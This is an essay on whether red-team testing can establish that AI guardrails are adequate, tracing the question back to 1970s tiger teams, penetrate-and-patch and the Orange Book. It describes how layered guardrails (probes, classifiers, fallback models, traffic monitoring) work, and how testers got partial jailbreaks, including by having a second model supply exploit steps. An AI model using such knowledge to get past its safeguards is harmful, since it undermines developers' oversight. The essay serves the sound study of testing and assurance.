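# Can Red Teaming Establish That AI Guardrails Are Adequate?

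## Red teaming, guardrails and three meanings of adequate

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its failures. CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, traces the name to military war games in which a "red" team played the enemy. Computer security later adopted the term, and AI developers borrowed it from there. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use red teams to attack their models' guardrails. Guardrails, which many companies call "safeguards", are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They include training the model to refuse, separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past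 its guardrails.

Developers, outside evaluators and governments cite red-team results when they judge whether a model is safe enough to release. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours attacking its guardrails without finding a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable attack that works on most dangerous requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold. SC Media, a computer security trade publication, cited the model's documentation as saying that testers made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks that each worked only on a particular, fairly simple task. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

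Those thousand hours of testing may show that the guardrails are hard to break, or only that these particular testers did not break them in the time they had. The institute's quick progress makes the more modest reading hard to dismiss. The answer depends partly on what "adequate" means, and before that on what the testers faced.

### From prompt to answer

A current model has several layers of guardrails, some of which are applied before anyone uses it. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, says this falls short because medicine and cyber defence need much of the same knowledge, and because a model can sometimes piece together a dangerous capability from harmless material. Developers can also limit who gets access to a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2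 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of its newest models, describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong guardrails on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser guardrails, and organisations apply for access through a verification programme.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version, describes how requests for help with cybersecurity are handled. A probe, which is a small detector trained on the model's internal activity that takes little compute to run, screens all traffic. Anything it flags as cyber-related goes to a classifier, a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The decision to block combines the probe's and the classifier's results. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a blocked request then passes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker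 model, which answers in Fable's place. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, which is true as long as the classifiers trigger.

If they do not fire, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capability. The slowest layer operates after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from models of this class so that it can look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests, which a check on any single exchange could miss.

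A tester can break through a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous, because developers set classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this buffer the safety margin. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) therefore grades jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin or slightly beyond it, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic said at the June launch that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. The slow layer is the last defence against them, and a test that stops at the first forbidden answer does not assess it.

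### Red teaming and its neighbours

People use "red teaming" loosely. Participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 agreed that the field had no established best practices, and CSET found the line between red teaming and measuring a model's capabilities especially unclear.

A fixed benchmark is the easiest kind of test to distinguish from red teaming. Testers give every model the same list of prompts and count the acceptable answers. Anthropic's list for Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. With the extra production guardrails switched off, the bare model responded harmlessly to 94.67 per cent of the harmful prompts, and the version in the consumer app, which has standing safety instructions, to 99.53 per cent. Those figures measure how the model responds to someone who asks once, but an attacker keeps trying. In one of Anthropic's red-team tests, an automated attacker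 gets 400 calls to the guarded model for each task, finds out when the guardrails have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point and try something else. A fixed list of prompts cannot include this kind of adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to how the defence behaves.

A capability evaluation measures the dangerous abilities that guardrails must contain, so testers run it with the guardrails off. Mythos 5.1, given known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, wrote complete working exploits (code that turns a software flaw into control over the program) in 245 of 250 trials. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers first checking whether a model has a dangerous capability and, if it does, then checking whether the guardrails contain it. The order matters because when testers extract nothing, the guardrails may have held or the model may lack the capability.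 CSET suggests that testers include an unguarded version of the model in the exercise, which would distinguish these explanations.

Penetration testing, whose early practitioners went by the name of tiger teams, is the older practice in computer security of authorised attempts to break into a system. It usually has a definite goal, unauthorised access to some machine or network. For a language model somebody has to decide first what counts as failure. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming is best understood as a branch of the older craft, and one that has dropped some of its discipline. Security teams agree formal rules of engagement and imitate particular adversaries. Drawing on an earlier review, Sinha and colleagues report that none of 99 papers on AI red teams described the stage before an engagement begins, where testers can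 work out which assets matter and how likely an attack on them is. They also point to a difference in what follows a find. A programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw with a small change to the code, whereas many flaws in AI models have no known fix. (Ordinary computing has a few of these too, such as the Spectre flaws in processors.)

In a bug bounty, a developer recruits attackers by publishing a scope and a scale of rewards, and pays anyone who submits a valid break. Fable 5's thousand hours came from a bug bounty. Participants choose how long to persist, which is presumably why the figure is an estimate.

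### What a test produces

A red-team exercise produces a set of breaks, a record of effort in hours or requests, and sometimes a success rate. All of these need more interpretation than they seem to. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. The firm reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic, which developed the model, reviewed the candidates and sorted them into three groups. One was permitted work, finding a flaw and patching it. Six produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got an exploit, but only after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. The number of breaks is therefore eleven, four or zero, depending on whether one counts the testers' candidates, the sessions that ended in an exploit, or the exploits that Fable 5.1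 produced alone.

Success rates depend just as much on the choice of denominator. Gray Swan, another testing firm, ran an automated attacker on 200 queries against the same model and got useful information for two, both on dual-use topics, meaning those with legitimate as well as harmful uses. That is 1 per cent of all queries, 2 per cent of the dual-use ones, or none of the 100 harmful ones. Whether a result is "clean" similarly depends on which jailbreaks count. The Fable 5 bounty was clean for universal jailbreaks but not for narrow ones.

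A red-teaming result also applies only to the exact system tested. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the ancestor of Anthropic's present classifiers, reported that a prototype had withstood thousands of hours of human red teaming for universal jailbreaks. That prototype refused many harmless requests. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 per cent, but Anthropic based its claim of similar robustness for that version on synthetic evaluations rather than on those hours of human red teaming.

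### Adequate in what sense

Guardrails have absolute adequacy if no input gets past them. They have bounded adequacy if no attacker within a stated threat model gets past them. A threat model is a description of who might attack, what skill, access, time and money they have, and what they want to achieve. Guardrails have risk adequacy if the harm still expected with them in place is acceptable.

Absolute adequacy implies bounded adequacy for any attacker who works by prompting. Otherwise the three come apart. Guardrails can satisfy a threat model and leave an unacceptable risk, if the threat model omits the attacker who matters. They can also fail against a modest attacker and leave hardly any risk, if what they protect is worth little. A crude formula for the expected harm makes the reason plain:

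$$H = \sum_i n_i \, p_i \, u_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of attackers of type $i$ who try, $p_i$ is the chance that one of them gets through before the developer intervenes, and $u_i$ is the harm from uplift, which is how much the AI model's help adds to what the attacker could do without it. Red teaming helps estimate only $p_i$, and only for attackers who resemble the testers. Estimates of $n_i$ and $u_i$ have to come from other sources. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to build models of this general kind, which combine data on how much effort it takes to break the guardrails with experts' estimates of how many adversaries exist and how hard they would try.

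The Trajectory Labs exercise shows that one result can have different implications for each meaning of adequate. The four sessions that ended in an exploit are enough to cast doubt on absolute adequacy, if they are counted as breaks. Absolute adequacy would still be an open question if there had been none, since 6,500 requests are a tiny fraction of those people could type. Whether the result supports bounded adequacy depends on what the threat model covers. It counts in the guardrails' favour if the attacker has about two working weeks and access to Fable 5.1 alone, but against them, at least on some tasks, if the attacker can also use a second model.

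The breaks hardly matter for risk adequacy. The vulnerabilities were already public, the testers had to do a lot of manual work, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. One of the four sessions concerned Log4Shell, a notorious 2021 flaw in widely used logging software. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks uses the same flaw in a thought experiment about a jailbreak that gets a model to discover Log4Shell. The jailbreak is serious in December 2021, on the assumption that no other tool could find the flaw then, but scores zero today, when every scanner detects it. A red-team report with identical numbers could therefore be grounds for holding a model back in one year and irrelevant a few years later.

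### What the result is for

Much red teaming doesn't raise this problem, because its purpose is to find flaws to repair. A break is useful to the developer once found, whether or not others remain. Anthropic, for example, uses attacks from its own automated red teamers to train its classifiers, which doesn't require concluding anything from a failure to find breaks.

Researchers also use red teaming to compare systems. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested both models with four families of automated attack over 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three other models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Static disguises of a request almost never worked any longer, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive. A comparison like this can be informative even if the attackers are weaker than real ones, so long as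 their weakness does not favour one system over the other. It can rank guardrails or kinds of attack, but it does not establish whether the best guardrails are adequate.

The dispute is about using red teaming to support a decision to release. The developer has to infer from "our testers found nothing" that "there is nothing that matters for real attackers to find", and people disagree about whether the testing gives any support for that inference.

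On one view, a clean result is no evidence of safety. It shows only that particular testers failed, which could happen because the guardrails were strong or because the testers looked in the wrong places. People in computer security came to distrust failed break-ins for much the same reason in the 1970s. On the other view, a clean result is limited evidence. Guardrails that any competent attacker could break in an afternoon would probably not survive a thousand hours of attack by people with money to gain, so surviving such an attack rules out some degree of weakness, and how much is partly a statistical question. A clean result would then support a claim of bounded adequacy against attackers like the testers, but it would support a claim about risk only when combined with other evidence. CSET's position is that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.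 Both views are consistent with this position, which leaves open whether a clean result is evidence of safety.

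## How computer security came to reject penetration testing as proof

The distrust of failed break-ins as proof of security grew out of a change in how people used computers. Early machines ran users' programs one after another, and users came back later for the output. Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, let many people use one machine seemingly at the same time, from terminals that could be in different buildings. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history of computer security in the US military, explains that time-sharing was attractive because programmers could correct a program while it ran instead of waiting hours to learn whether it had worked. By 1963, one system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology served up to 24 users at once.

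### Cleared and uncleared users on one machine

All those users' programs and data were now together in the computer's main memory, and only the operating system, the program that allocates memory and processor time, kept them apart. Its failures mattered less to universities than to the armed services, which had secrets that some people who needed the computer were not cleared to see.

They usually avoided relying on the operating system at all. They put the computer and its terminals behind guards and locks, then either cleared every user to the level of the most secret file or gave each level of secrecy its own machine or its own hours. This was safe but expensive. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, put the cost at about $100 million a year, mostly in extra equipment and staff. Some Air Force commands also wanted people without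 clearance to write and run programs on machines that held classified files. That would require an operating system that could withstand a user trying to defeat it.

At a computing conference in the spring of 1967, two speakers described the security risks of shared computers. Willis Ware, of the Rand Corporation, warned that one user's information might reach another. Bernard Peters, of the National Security Agency, argued that the operating system had to treat every user's program as hostile. Some commercial products stopped a program from overwriting another's memory but not from reading it, which left any secrets there exposed. Peters also expected some authority to approve each system before use, so he advised designers to keep the critical code small. He said the part that takes control back from a user's program had to be certified free of error "for all possible inputs and timing".

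A task force under Ware soon acknowledged that no series of tests could meet that standard. The Defense Science Board set up the task force in October 1967, after a defence contractor proposed earlier that year to sell commercial customers time on a computer it used for a classified aircraft project, and the Department of Defense discovered it had no policy on the matter. The task force's classified report of February 1970, usually known as the Ware report, applied the rules for paper documents to computers. Someone with a secret clearance could read files marked secret or lower, but not those marked top secret.

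The rule was hard to enforce because a calculation can produce a figure more sensitive than the data that went into it, so the system might have to raise a job's classification while the job ran. Operating systems had also grown so large, the task force wrote, that "it is impossible to exhaustively test for every conceivable set of conditions". The task force wanted designers to divide the system into modules and describe each one fully with flowcharts, so that analysts could examine its security on paper.

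Roger Schell, then an Air Force major, thought the task force had listed the problems but offered "almost nothing by way of solutions". In February 1972 he commissioned a study, which James Anderson, a computer consultant, wrote up that October on behalf of a panel of specialists.

### What the tiger teams did

Before the 1967 conference, Rand had tried, on the government's behalf, to get around the controls of early time-sharing systems. Other tiger teams followed, and Anderson wrote that "none of the known tiger team efforts has failed to date". He estimated that one person who knew a system could find and exploit a flaw in it within a month, using less than $1,000 worth of computer time.

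*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) gives a worked example, an attack on a Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The operators knew that a user who could write unrestricted programs was dangerous, so they had removed the most powerful programming language and left terminal users with BASIC and a cut-down FORTRAN. The attackers concentrated on FORTRAN because they judged BASIC harder to attack. They rehearsed on a similar machine at another site and found that the restrictions blocked several ways out of the language but left one kind of statement unchecked, which let them run their own code. A second flaw, in GCOS itself, then let them obtain other users' names and passwords without leaving a trace.

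Schell (1979) described further cases in *Computer Security*, an article in an Air Force journal, all from evaluations he had taken part in. His team worked as an ordinary user with access to a small part of the system. On an IBM 370 that held confidential procurement files, they asked for the password file by name and the machine printed it. In the Pentagon, GCOS left a copy of some passwords in memory where a user could print them. An intelligence organisation then put considerable effort into repairing much the same system, and the team bypassed the repairs. When a major command and control project also chose GCOS, its advocates pointed out that the contract required security. The team's evaluation concluded that the computer was "not only insecure but insecurable".

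Multics was a more serious test because Anderson's panel had thought it among the best starting points for a secure system, and Schell considered its security design the best his team had seen. He and Paul Karger published their evaluation in 1974. The design was good, but the programmers had taken a shortcut to save time. Multics checked that a user had the right to make a request before carrying it out, but the user could change the request between the two steps. The team developed this attack on an Air Force laboratory machine, used it to get a large university's encrypted password list, and broke the cipher. They also deleted the record that Multics kept of their intrusions.

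Honeywell then produced a new Multics computer that corrected every flaw the team had reported. The team went to the company's plant in Phoenix and broke into the new computer through a flaw that the corrections had created.

The best-documented case from outside this military circle came from a university course. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* (Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues, 1980) describes how twelve students at the University of Michigan spent one semester attacking the university's own time-sharing system, which had about 25,000 authorised accounts. The computing centre invited the attack and supplied the system's internal documentation and code, because the designers meant the system to be secure even against users who had read all of this material. The students knew operating systems but had no formal training in breaking into them. They found several ways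 to take complete control, ways to get free computer time, and a rare sequence of instructions that halted the whole system.

### Did every attempt succeed?

MacKenzie and Pottinger summarise the Anderson panel as finding that tiger teams succeeded whenever they attacked an existing system, which is a slightly broader claim than the evidence supports.

Anderson wrote only of the *known* efforts, and some failures may have gone unrecorded because unsuccessful teams had less to publish and much of the work was classified. Schell's wording varies. In one passage he wrote that his team found serious weaknesses in every case within hours or days. In another he wrote that "few if any" controls had kept a tiger team out, which allows for an exception he does not describe. The military sources are also not independent of one another. Schell commissioned Anderson's study, contributed one of the attacks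 in its second volume, and took part in the evaluations he later wrote about.

"Every attempt succeeded" is true only if an attempt means the whole effort against a system, rather than a single line of attack. The Michigan students broke the system's security, but many of their individual attacks failed, and the part that manages users' files withstood every attack that did not first compromise a lower layer of the system.

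Finally, nearly all these systems let the attacker write programs, and most came from manufacturers who had guarded only against accidents. Anderson was less worried about systems that only let users query a database. Those could still leak information, but they usually gave an attacker too few tools to take over the machine.

Even so, the cases make it very hard to believe that a general-purpose operating system of the 1970s could keep out a hostile programmer. The Michigan study is important evidence because the researchers had no stake in the Air Force's plans and got much the same result.

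This record contained no failed attacks, so the critics could learn little from it about what such a failure would show. Schell recognized this gap. He thought the Air Force was in a sense lucky that security was so poor, and that "the greater danger" would come once a tiger team failed and people found it plausible to call the system secure for that reason. The critics of the 1970s were therefore arguing against treating clean results as proof before they had any, and they drew support from what happened when testers returned to systems that had already been tested and repaired.

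### The flaw hypothesis method

One response to the weaknesses of tiger teams was to make them more methodical. Clark Weissman of the System Development Corporation, a Rand offshoot, published the flaw hypothesis method in 1973, and Richard Linde described its use against operating systems in 1975. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, contrasted it with ordinary testing, in which a tester checks that a program meets its specification. Because nobody writes specifications for flaws, a tester using the flaw hypothesis method has to imagine what an unknown flaw would be like and then look for it.

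In the method's first step, the team sets a goal, decides what access its imaginary attacker has, and learns how the system works. At Michigan this took the first few weeks and included lectures from the staff who maintained each component. The students then split into three groups, each responsible for part of the software.

Next the team lists suspected flaws. Weissman suggested places to look, including the history of similar systems, unclear passages in the design, ways around a control, and practices that the manuals forbid. The team ranks the suspected flaws by how likely each one is, how serious it would be, and how much work it would take to check.

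The testers then check each suspected flaw, mostly on paper, by thinking it through and comparing it with the documentation and the code. They test it on the live machine only if it still seems plausible and they cannot settle the question on paper. The Michigan team kept a written record of every suspected flaw, confirmed or not, so that it knew what it had already covered.

The last analytical step is to generalise, which is where the method improved most on unguided hacking. Early in the project, the students found a mistake in how the system handled a list of addresses supplied by a user's program. The system checked that every address was permitted and then stored its results at those addresses. But the list was in memory that the user controlled, so the first result could overwrite a later address that had already been checked. Multics had similarly left a gap between checking a request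 and acting on it. The students found the same mistake in several other routines.

They also worked out that it mattered because anyone who could write to a protected area of memory controlled everything else. That area held each user's identity, privileges and accounts, as well as the switch that turned protection off. So while each group kept examining its own part of the software, all of them also searched for other ways to gain that control, which produced several complete break-ins. Weissman's later version adds a stage in which the team recommends how to eliminate the flaws, from a small repair to a redesign.

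All this made testing systematic but not complete. Hebbard and colleagues wrote that no study could be sure of finding "all or even a given fraction" of a system's flaws. In their own study, the students were finding flaws at an increasing rate when the semester ended. Hebbard and colleagues attributed this to growing skill, and they may have been right, but it means that their total reflects the length of the course at least as much as the number of flaws. In *Security*, a later paper on the limits of testing, Irvine wrote that the assurance such a study gives is proportional to the team's expertise.

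The students nevertheless concluded that the system gave its users excellent security. They had found only a few critical flaws, the computing centre had repaired them, and exploiting another would take intimate knowledge of the system's internals. Their conclusion is reasonable as a comparison with other systems of the day, and it fits their stated goal of making a break-in more trouble than it was worth. It would not have satisfied the Air Force, which imagined its adversary as a foreign intelligence service with plenty of time to learn the system's internals.

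### The case against penetrate and patch

Penetrate and patch is the cycle of breaking into a system, repairing the flaw, and treating the repaired system as secure. Anderson's panel called patching "futile" for separating users with different clearances unless the designers first had a better technical foundation. The panel's reasoning is clearest in Anderson's estimates, in 1972 dollars, of what different remedies would cost the system's owner and a malicious user.

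| State of the system | Cost to the owner | Cost of breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| As delivered | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts of the system rewritten | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigned and rebuilt | $10 million | "Blocked" |

On these figures, half a million dollars of repairs added $5,000 to the attacker's costs. The estimates are rough, and the last entry was a forecast about a kind of system that the panel was asking the Air Force to develop. But a real case supports the second row. After a successful break-in, the owner and the manufacturer of one large system spent 10 to 15 person-years making over 250 changes to it. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of work, though Anderson had estimated three months for a repaired system.

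The argument that this pattern was no accident has four premises, which Anderson and Schell supplied between them.

**Testers can try only a sample of possible attacks.** Schell pointed out that trying every possible program against a system would take longer than the sun will last. A real team tries a minute fraction, and its choice depends on who is in it. Anderson concluded that if the team fails, "the security state of the system is unknown". Schell added that, in his experience, new teams tended to find new holes even after earlier teams "have found all they could". This is the closest the record comes to direct evidence that clean results can miss holes, because a team that has found all it can is getting clean results. Schell gave no count of how often it happened.

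He also drew a parallel with Germany, which trusted its Enigma cipher machine throughout the Second World War because it knew of no way to break it, while Britain was reading the messages. He concluded that "the absence of demonstrated compromise is absolutely not a demonstration of security".

**Repairs leave the design unchanged and can add flaws.** In most systems of the time, the hardware confined users' programs to their own areas of memory but lifted this restriction while the operating system was running. GCOS III and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, most of which ran without the restriction. An error in almost any of them might expose the whole machine, and fixing one error left the others in place. Anderson distinguished such patching from rewriting parts of a system to follow a sound model. The panel thought rewriting was worth investigating but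 did not have much hope for it.

Schell explained why the repairs were suspect. Holes came from "human oversight in dealing with a difficult design problem" and seldom from stupidity, so whoever wrote a repair faced the same difficulty as whoever had made the mistake. His clearest example is the Phoenix break-in. Anderson's case of the 250 changes supports this point less strongly, because Anderson does not explain whether the second team used an old flaw or a new one.

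Schell called penetrate and patch "a rather unbalanced contest" because the designer had to find every hole, while the attacker needed only one. The attacker could also perfect an attack on his own copy of the machine, where nobody would notice his failures. In Schell's experience, even junior professionals succeeded when assigned to attack a system.

An attacker's advantage over a defender depends on how much access a single flaw gives. At Michigan, one flaw could give access to everything, because each layer of the system trusted the one below it. If each flaw had exposed only a single file, a few remaining flaws would have mattered much less. This premise therefore depends on the previous one, that the design let a small mistake compromise the whole system.

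**A planted trapdoor may never be found.** Tiger teams mostly looked for accidental flaws, but an enemy might have someone insert a few instructions that bypass the security checks when given a secret signal. Schell's team did this to Multics with fewer than 10 instructions in a system of about 100,000. They put the trapdoor in the manufacturer's master copy, so it went out to every customer. The manufacturer couldn't find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked.

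Testing from outside would not have done better. Irvine calculated how long it would take to find a trapdoor that opens for one eight-character name with one eight-character password. There are about 10<sup>38</sup> combinations. A billion machines, each trying 10 million combinations a second, would take about 10<sup>14</sup> years, or about 10,000 times the age of the universe.

The threat was more speculative than the others. Anderson acknowledged that nobody had evidence of a malicious trapdoor in the commercial systems of the day, although he saw no technical obstacle to planting one. But the other three premises leave open the reply that enough skilled testers with enough time would eventually find whatever a real attacker could. This premise rules out that reply, because an attacker who knows the secret signal doesn't have to search.

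### What the critics did not claim

None of these critics wanted to stop penetration testing. Weissman, who devised its best-known method, sat on Anderson's panel. He later dismissed "hack and patch" as a losing approach for much the same reason as Schell. But he also argued that a methodical penetration test examines more of a system than any other technique, from the written policy to the hardware and the habits of its operators. Such a test can show, for example, that an operator will install any tape that arrives in the post, which a mathematical proof about the design cannot.

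Critics who rejected penetration testing as proof of security also used break-ins to make their own case. A successful attack refutes a claim of security no matter how skilled the testers were or how many flaws remain. Schell's article is largely a series of such refutations, each answering a different assurance: that a commercial product was good enough, that government designers would do better, or that the contract required security. Weissman wrote that penetration tests had served as "shock therapy" for managers who doubted that they were vulnerable.

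The tiger teams' break-ins had mixed success in persuading people. Anderson's panel used their record to argue for a development programme of about $8 million, and the Air Force did fund work on a new design. But by the time Schell wrote, it had ordered the programme ended with a full prototype still unfinished. According to Schell, some of those who minimised the threat wanted examples of enemy agents caught in the act and did not accept a friendly team's break-in as evidence.

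The critics still thought that secure computing was possible. The panel described the problem as "neither hopeless nor solved". It proposed routing every access to data through one mechanism, the reference monitor, small enough for people to analyse completely. Schell insisted that a computer too weak to separate hostile users could be perfectly safe in a locked room where every user had clearance for everything on it. He and Anderson rejected the specific inference that an operating system could be trusted to separate hostile users because a penetration test had failed to break into it.

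The official scheme that followed, the US government's Orange Book of 1983, still included penetration testing in its ratings of how far a computer system could be trusted. As Weissman described the rules, a system could earn one of the higher ratings only if a penetration test had found no flaws in it. Approval also required evidence about how the system had been designed and built.

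## The assurance and verification regimes that followed

The reference monitor, an idea that Anderson's panel took from Roger Schell, was to be one small mechanism that made every decision about access and that no other program could override. Analysts could then ignore most of the operating system's remaining code. The aim was assurance, or grounds for confidence in a system that come from its design, construction and analysis as well as from tests.

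### The reference monitor and the security kernel

The reference monitor is an abstract description of such a mechanism. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks whether the program and its user have permission. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir by Orange Book co-author Schaefer, quotes the panel's three requirements. The mechanism must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for analysts to examine and test completely.

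If an attacker can alter the mechanism, its checks are worthless. If some programs can skip the checks, security also depends on those programs, so the panel wanted them to be equally tamperproof and open to analysis. The third requirement matters because a huge mechanism might work perfectly without anyone being able to establish that it did, and the panel concluded that there would then be no basis for certifying the system.

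A security kernel is the software that implements a reference monitor. It runs directly on the hardware, underneath the rest of the operating system, and other programs have to go through it to reach any data. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe an early demonstration kernel, built for the Air Force by the research contractor MITRE, that had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, less than a hundredth of the size of GCOS III with its supporting software. A small kernel also made a planted trapdoor less likely, because fewer people worked on the code. When the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment developed a kernel in the 1980s, it kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from the company's network.

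A program's size turned out to be a poor guide to whether people could analyse it. According to Schaefer, when some companies limited the length of each module, their programmers split long routines into pieces that called one another, which made the code harder to follow. The first draft of the Orange Book therefore required a simple organisation instead of a small size.

### Why a policy had to come first

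Nobody can prove a kernel correct without first stating exactly what it should do. Irvine points out that a system that perfectly implements a flawed policy will never be secure. Schell had a further reason for wanting a mathematical model of security. Evaluators would only have to verify that the kernel implemented the model, instead of attempting the impossible task of going through an almost endless list of possible attacks.

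The model that prevailed came from David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula at MITRE. It gives a level, such as unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, to every subject (a user, or a program acting for one) and every object (such as a file). Writing $L(s)$ for the subject's level and $L(o)$ for the object's, its two main rules are, in the slightly simplified form that the Orange Book adopted:

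$$s \text{ may read } o \text{ only if } L(s) \ge L(o)$$

$$s \text{ may write to } o \text{ only if } L(o) \ge L(s)$$

People usually call these "no read up" and "no write down". The first was already the rule for paper documents. The second had no paper equivalent because offices trusted cleared staff not to copy secrets into unclassified memos, but they had no reason to trust a program in the same way.

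Suppose an officer with a secret clearance uses a charting program that someone else wrote. The program contains a Trojan horse, hidden code that copies whatever the program reads into an unclassified file. The first rule doesn't stop the theft, because the officer may read a secret report and so may a program acting for the officer. The second rule stops it without the kernel having to detect that the program is malicious, because a program running at the secret level cannot write to an unclassified file.

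Bell and LaPadula also proved a result that they called the Basic Security Theorem. In simplified notation, let $z_0$ be the system's starting state and $W(z,r)$ the state it moves to from state $z$ after request $r$. If

$$\text{Secure}(z_0) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Secure}(z) \Rightarrow \text{Secure}(W(z,r)) \ \text{ for all } z \text{ and } r,$$

then every state the system can reach is secure. This is ordinary mathematical induction, but it covers every possible sequence of requests, including those that no tester would think of. It was the first real answer to the objection that testers can try only a sample of attacks. Schell told an Air Force audience in 1979 that a kernel design proved in this way was "penetration-proof".

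That conclusion depends on how "secure" is defined. In 1985 John McLean, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, described an imaginary System Z that responds to any request by lowering every subject and object to the lowest security level. Everyone can then read everything without breaking either rule, and McLean argued that the theorem therefore holds for System Z. Whether this refutes Bell and LaPadula's model is controversial. An extra rule against changing levels would exclude System Z, but the theorem doesn't show when such a rule is missing.

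### What the Orange Book required

The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), the final version of the Orange Book, turned these ideas into a scale for rating commercial products. Manufacturers submitted their systems, a centre within the National Security Agency evaluated them free of charge, and government buyers could choose from the resulting list. Each class on the scale kept the requirements of the classes below it and added more.

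| Class | Main additions | What testing had to show |
|---|---|---|
| D | None, since the system failed to qualify for a higher class | Nothing |
| C1 | Controls on who can use which files, with design and test documents | The controls work as documented and have no obvious bypass |
| C2 | Records that tie actions to individual users | There are also no obvious flaws in the separation of resources or the protection of those records |
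| B1 | Security levels, the read and write rules, and a model of the policy | Experts have analysed the design and code, and the flaws they found are gone |
| B2 | A formal policy model, a full description of the interface, and a search for hidden channels | The system is "relatively resistant to penetration" |
| B3 | A mechanism that meets the three reference-monitor requirements | The system is "highly resistant to penetration" |
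| A1 | A formal specification, shown to agree with the policy model and mapped to the code | Testers find no design flaws and at most a few correctable coding flaws |

Most of the assurance came from testing up to B1, and more of it came from the structure of the design above that level. Penetration testing remained one requirement among several. Even an A1 system did not need a completely clean result, so the text is slightly more lenient than Weissman's account of the rules. Evaluators could find a few coding flaws, have the manufacturer correct them, and still award the rating if they had "reasonable confidence that few remain", though the Department of Defense did not quantify "few" or "reasonable".

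At A1, testing also helped show that the running code matched the specification, because formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification) covered only the design. A manufacturer had to show, partly by such proof, that the specification agreed with the policy model, but could compare the specification with the code less formally. Early drafts included a class A2, which would have required proof about the code itself, but Schaefer recalls that the authors removed it because no developer could do that at the time.

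Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem-proving programs, called this arrangement a "travesty of mathematical proof". One team could write the code while another wrote and verified a specification, and nothing guaranteed that the code matched the specification. Peter Neumann, who worked on verification at the research institute SRI, thought proving the design was the sensible choice. He argued that products changed so fast that a complete proof would describe an obsolete version, and that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He used proof mainly to find mistakes in the design.

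Experience at the System Development Corporation gives some support to Boyer and Moore's complaint. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that on an early project there, the code was finished before the specification, and the mathematicians ended up deriving the specification from the finished program. The company did better on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, where it trained its programmers and mathematicians in each other's methods and had the mathematicians review the code.

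### How few systems reached the top

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998. Four were at A1 and 11 at B2 or B3, which leaves 61 at B1 or below. Some products were evaluated more than once, so fewer than 15 different systems reached B2 or higher. The evaluation centre's staff had called B1 "training wheels" and assumed that manufacturers would soon move on to the higher classes.

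Proof was slow and few people could do it. The Encrypted Packet Interface, one of the few verification projects of the period to be completed successfully, had a little over 4,000 lines of code. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, specialists on it verified perhaps two to six lines per working day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists anywhere. At that rate, one specialist would take between seven and twenty years to prove a kernel of 10,000 lines. SCOMP, a Honeywell system and the first to earn an A1 rating, had a kernel of about that size and as much trusted code outside it, which helps explain why A1 required proof only of the design.

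More ambitious projects did not finish. SRI's Provably Secure Operating System had a 400-page formal specification, but after seven years the researchers suggested that its initials might better stand for "potentially secure operating system". A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 per cent of a kernel and then stopped. Autodin II, a military network with a verified kernel, ran two and a half years late, partly because of a court fight over what "formal specification" meant. The Department of Defense cancelled it in 1982.

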